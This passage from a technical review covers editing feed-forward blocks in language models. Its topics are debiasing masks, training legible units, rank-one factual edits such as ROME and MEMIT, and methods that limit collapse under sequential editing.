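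However, the formula doesn't match the method's description. As printed, $g$ is 0.5 when both scores are zero and about 0.86 when both are 1, so the mask weakens the selected units most when it detects no bias. This may be a misprint, but the formula also implies that the mask never removes more than half of an activation. Qin and colleagues found that halving critical units does far less harm than zeroing them, so some of the advantage may come from weakening the units less instead of from better timing. A version with a fixed mask scored 0.77 for knowledge, between the other two. The method also masks "hidden activations" in each layer, which may not be feed-forward neurons, so it is stronger evidence for reversible edits in general than for editing feed-forward blocks.

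### Training the units to be legible

Researchers can also try to train a model whose neurons have clear functions from the start. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) replaces ordinary neurons with units that each combine two detectors, $A$ and $B$, with values between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes $AB$, which is high when both detectors are on, and another computes $A(1-B)$, which is high when $A$ is on and $B$ is off.

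A detector is easy to read if it is clearly on or off, so training adds a penalty, $v(1-v)$, that is largest at a value of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The penalty made many detectors useless. Over many tokens, a detector with mean $\mu$ has an average penalty of

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

A detector that is on for half the tokens and off for the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A detector that is always on also has a penalty of zero, so training can satisfy the penalty by making a detector constant, in which case it carries no information. Only 2% of the feed-forward detectors ended up both decisive and responsive to the input. Perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, was 240, compared with 153 when the feed-forward detectors had no such penalty.

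Oskin fixed this by adding a second penalty for detectors whose variance falls below 0.003. The share of working detectors rose to 25% and perplexity fell to 144. Letting each unit learn how much to behave like an ordinary neuron raised the share to 78%.

Editing the new units has less effect on tokens where they are inactive. Oskin changed units' output vectors to promote chosen words. For edits of equal strength, this side effect was 184 times smaller than in an ordinary model in layers 6 to 8, and 52 times smaller in layers 9 to 11. However, a unit that is usually off has little chance to affect those tokens, and the total change over all tokens was only 1.4 times smaller.

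Making units easier to interpret didn't confine concepts to single units either. Zeroing any one $AB$ unit barely changed the model's error, but zeroing all of them nearly doubled perplexity. In the first layer, four directions could restore 95% of what these units contributed, while layers 9 and 10 needed about 256 of the model's 768 directions. Single units could detect newlines and digits, but more abstract patterns stayed spread over many units. With an added penalty on units that fire together, one concept that had involved 562 units could be edited at a single unit, without lowering the quality measures. These results come from one run of each model, all with 125 million parameters, and the method requires training from scratch.

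### Writing facts into feed-forward blocks

Factual editing is the clearest counterexample to the idea that feed-forward blocks resist targeted change, because its main methods write to these blocks by design. As *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) recounts, two methods called ROME and MEMIT established the approach in 2022 and 2023. They treat $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ as a memory. The neuron activations that a subject produces are a key $k$, and the block's output $W_{\mathrm{down}}k$ is the value stored under it. To replace the value under key $k_*$ with a new one, $v_*$, the simplest update is

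$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{\lVert k_*\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. A key perpendicular to $k_*$ keeps its old value, while any other key's value changes in proportion to the key's overlap with $k_*$. In the two-neuron example, rewriting the value for $\mathbf{u}$ leaves the value for $\mathbf{v}$ unchanged but adds 60% of the change to the value for $\mathbf{w}$. ROME and MEMIT add terms that reduce this interference.

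Bias is harder to edit this precisely. When *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* used MEMIT to make LLaMA 7B predict "he" or "she" at random after profession prompts, perplexity stayed at 26.1, but the stereotype coefficient fell only from 0.235 to 0.209. According to the paper, this was because the edits affected only the professions used for editing. Unlike a fact, which has a few specific keys, a stereotype applies to many subjects, including ones that no editor has listed.

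### How edited models collapse

Factual editing can also destabilise a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) applied single ROME edits to fresh copies of GPT-J. A few of these edits raised perplexity to very high levels, and one of the affected models generated meaningless text when tested.

At least part of the problem was a software fault. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced sudden collapse to the original implementation, in which some edits changed the weights enormously. With a corrected version, the changes were orders of magnitude smaller, and GPT-J kept its general abilities through 5,000 consecutive edits. The early collapses therefore don't prove that feed-forward blocks are inherently fragile.

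*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits gradually distort the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices, which general abilities depend on. Its remedy, REVIVE, filters out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions. The importance of the strongest directions fits LASER's results, where deleting the weakest directions of late blocks did little harm.

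*AlphaEdit* (2024) uses projection to protect old knowledge. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to preserve, it finds a projection $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$ and applies each update $\Delta$ as $\Delta P$. Then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the preserved keys should keep their values however many edits follow. The two-neuron example shows the difficulty. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the only key to protect, edits along $\mathbf{u}$ are safe. If $\mathbf{w}$ needs protection too, the two keys span the whole plane and no safe direction remains.

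*BetaEdit* (2026) reports that in real models, a realistic sample of keys usually spans every direction, so AlphaEdit has to approximate the protected space. In Llama-3-8B, the protected values drifted further with each round of edits, often by more than under MEMIT, which doesn't guarantee their protection. This drift is a measurable effect of entanglement. Each edit takes effect, but old and new knowledge share directions, so interference accumulates.

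Other recent methods postpone collapse much further. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies lifelong normalisation, which rescales each edit based on earlier ones. With this step, early edits made later ones more stable, and removing it caused immediate collapse. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In its examples from Llama-3-8B, the model still answered questions about both early and recent edits correctly after 20,000 edits, while competing methods often produced broken text or lost earlier edits. However, those examples test only the edited facts, and *BetaEdit* found drift in knowledge that nobody had meant to change.
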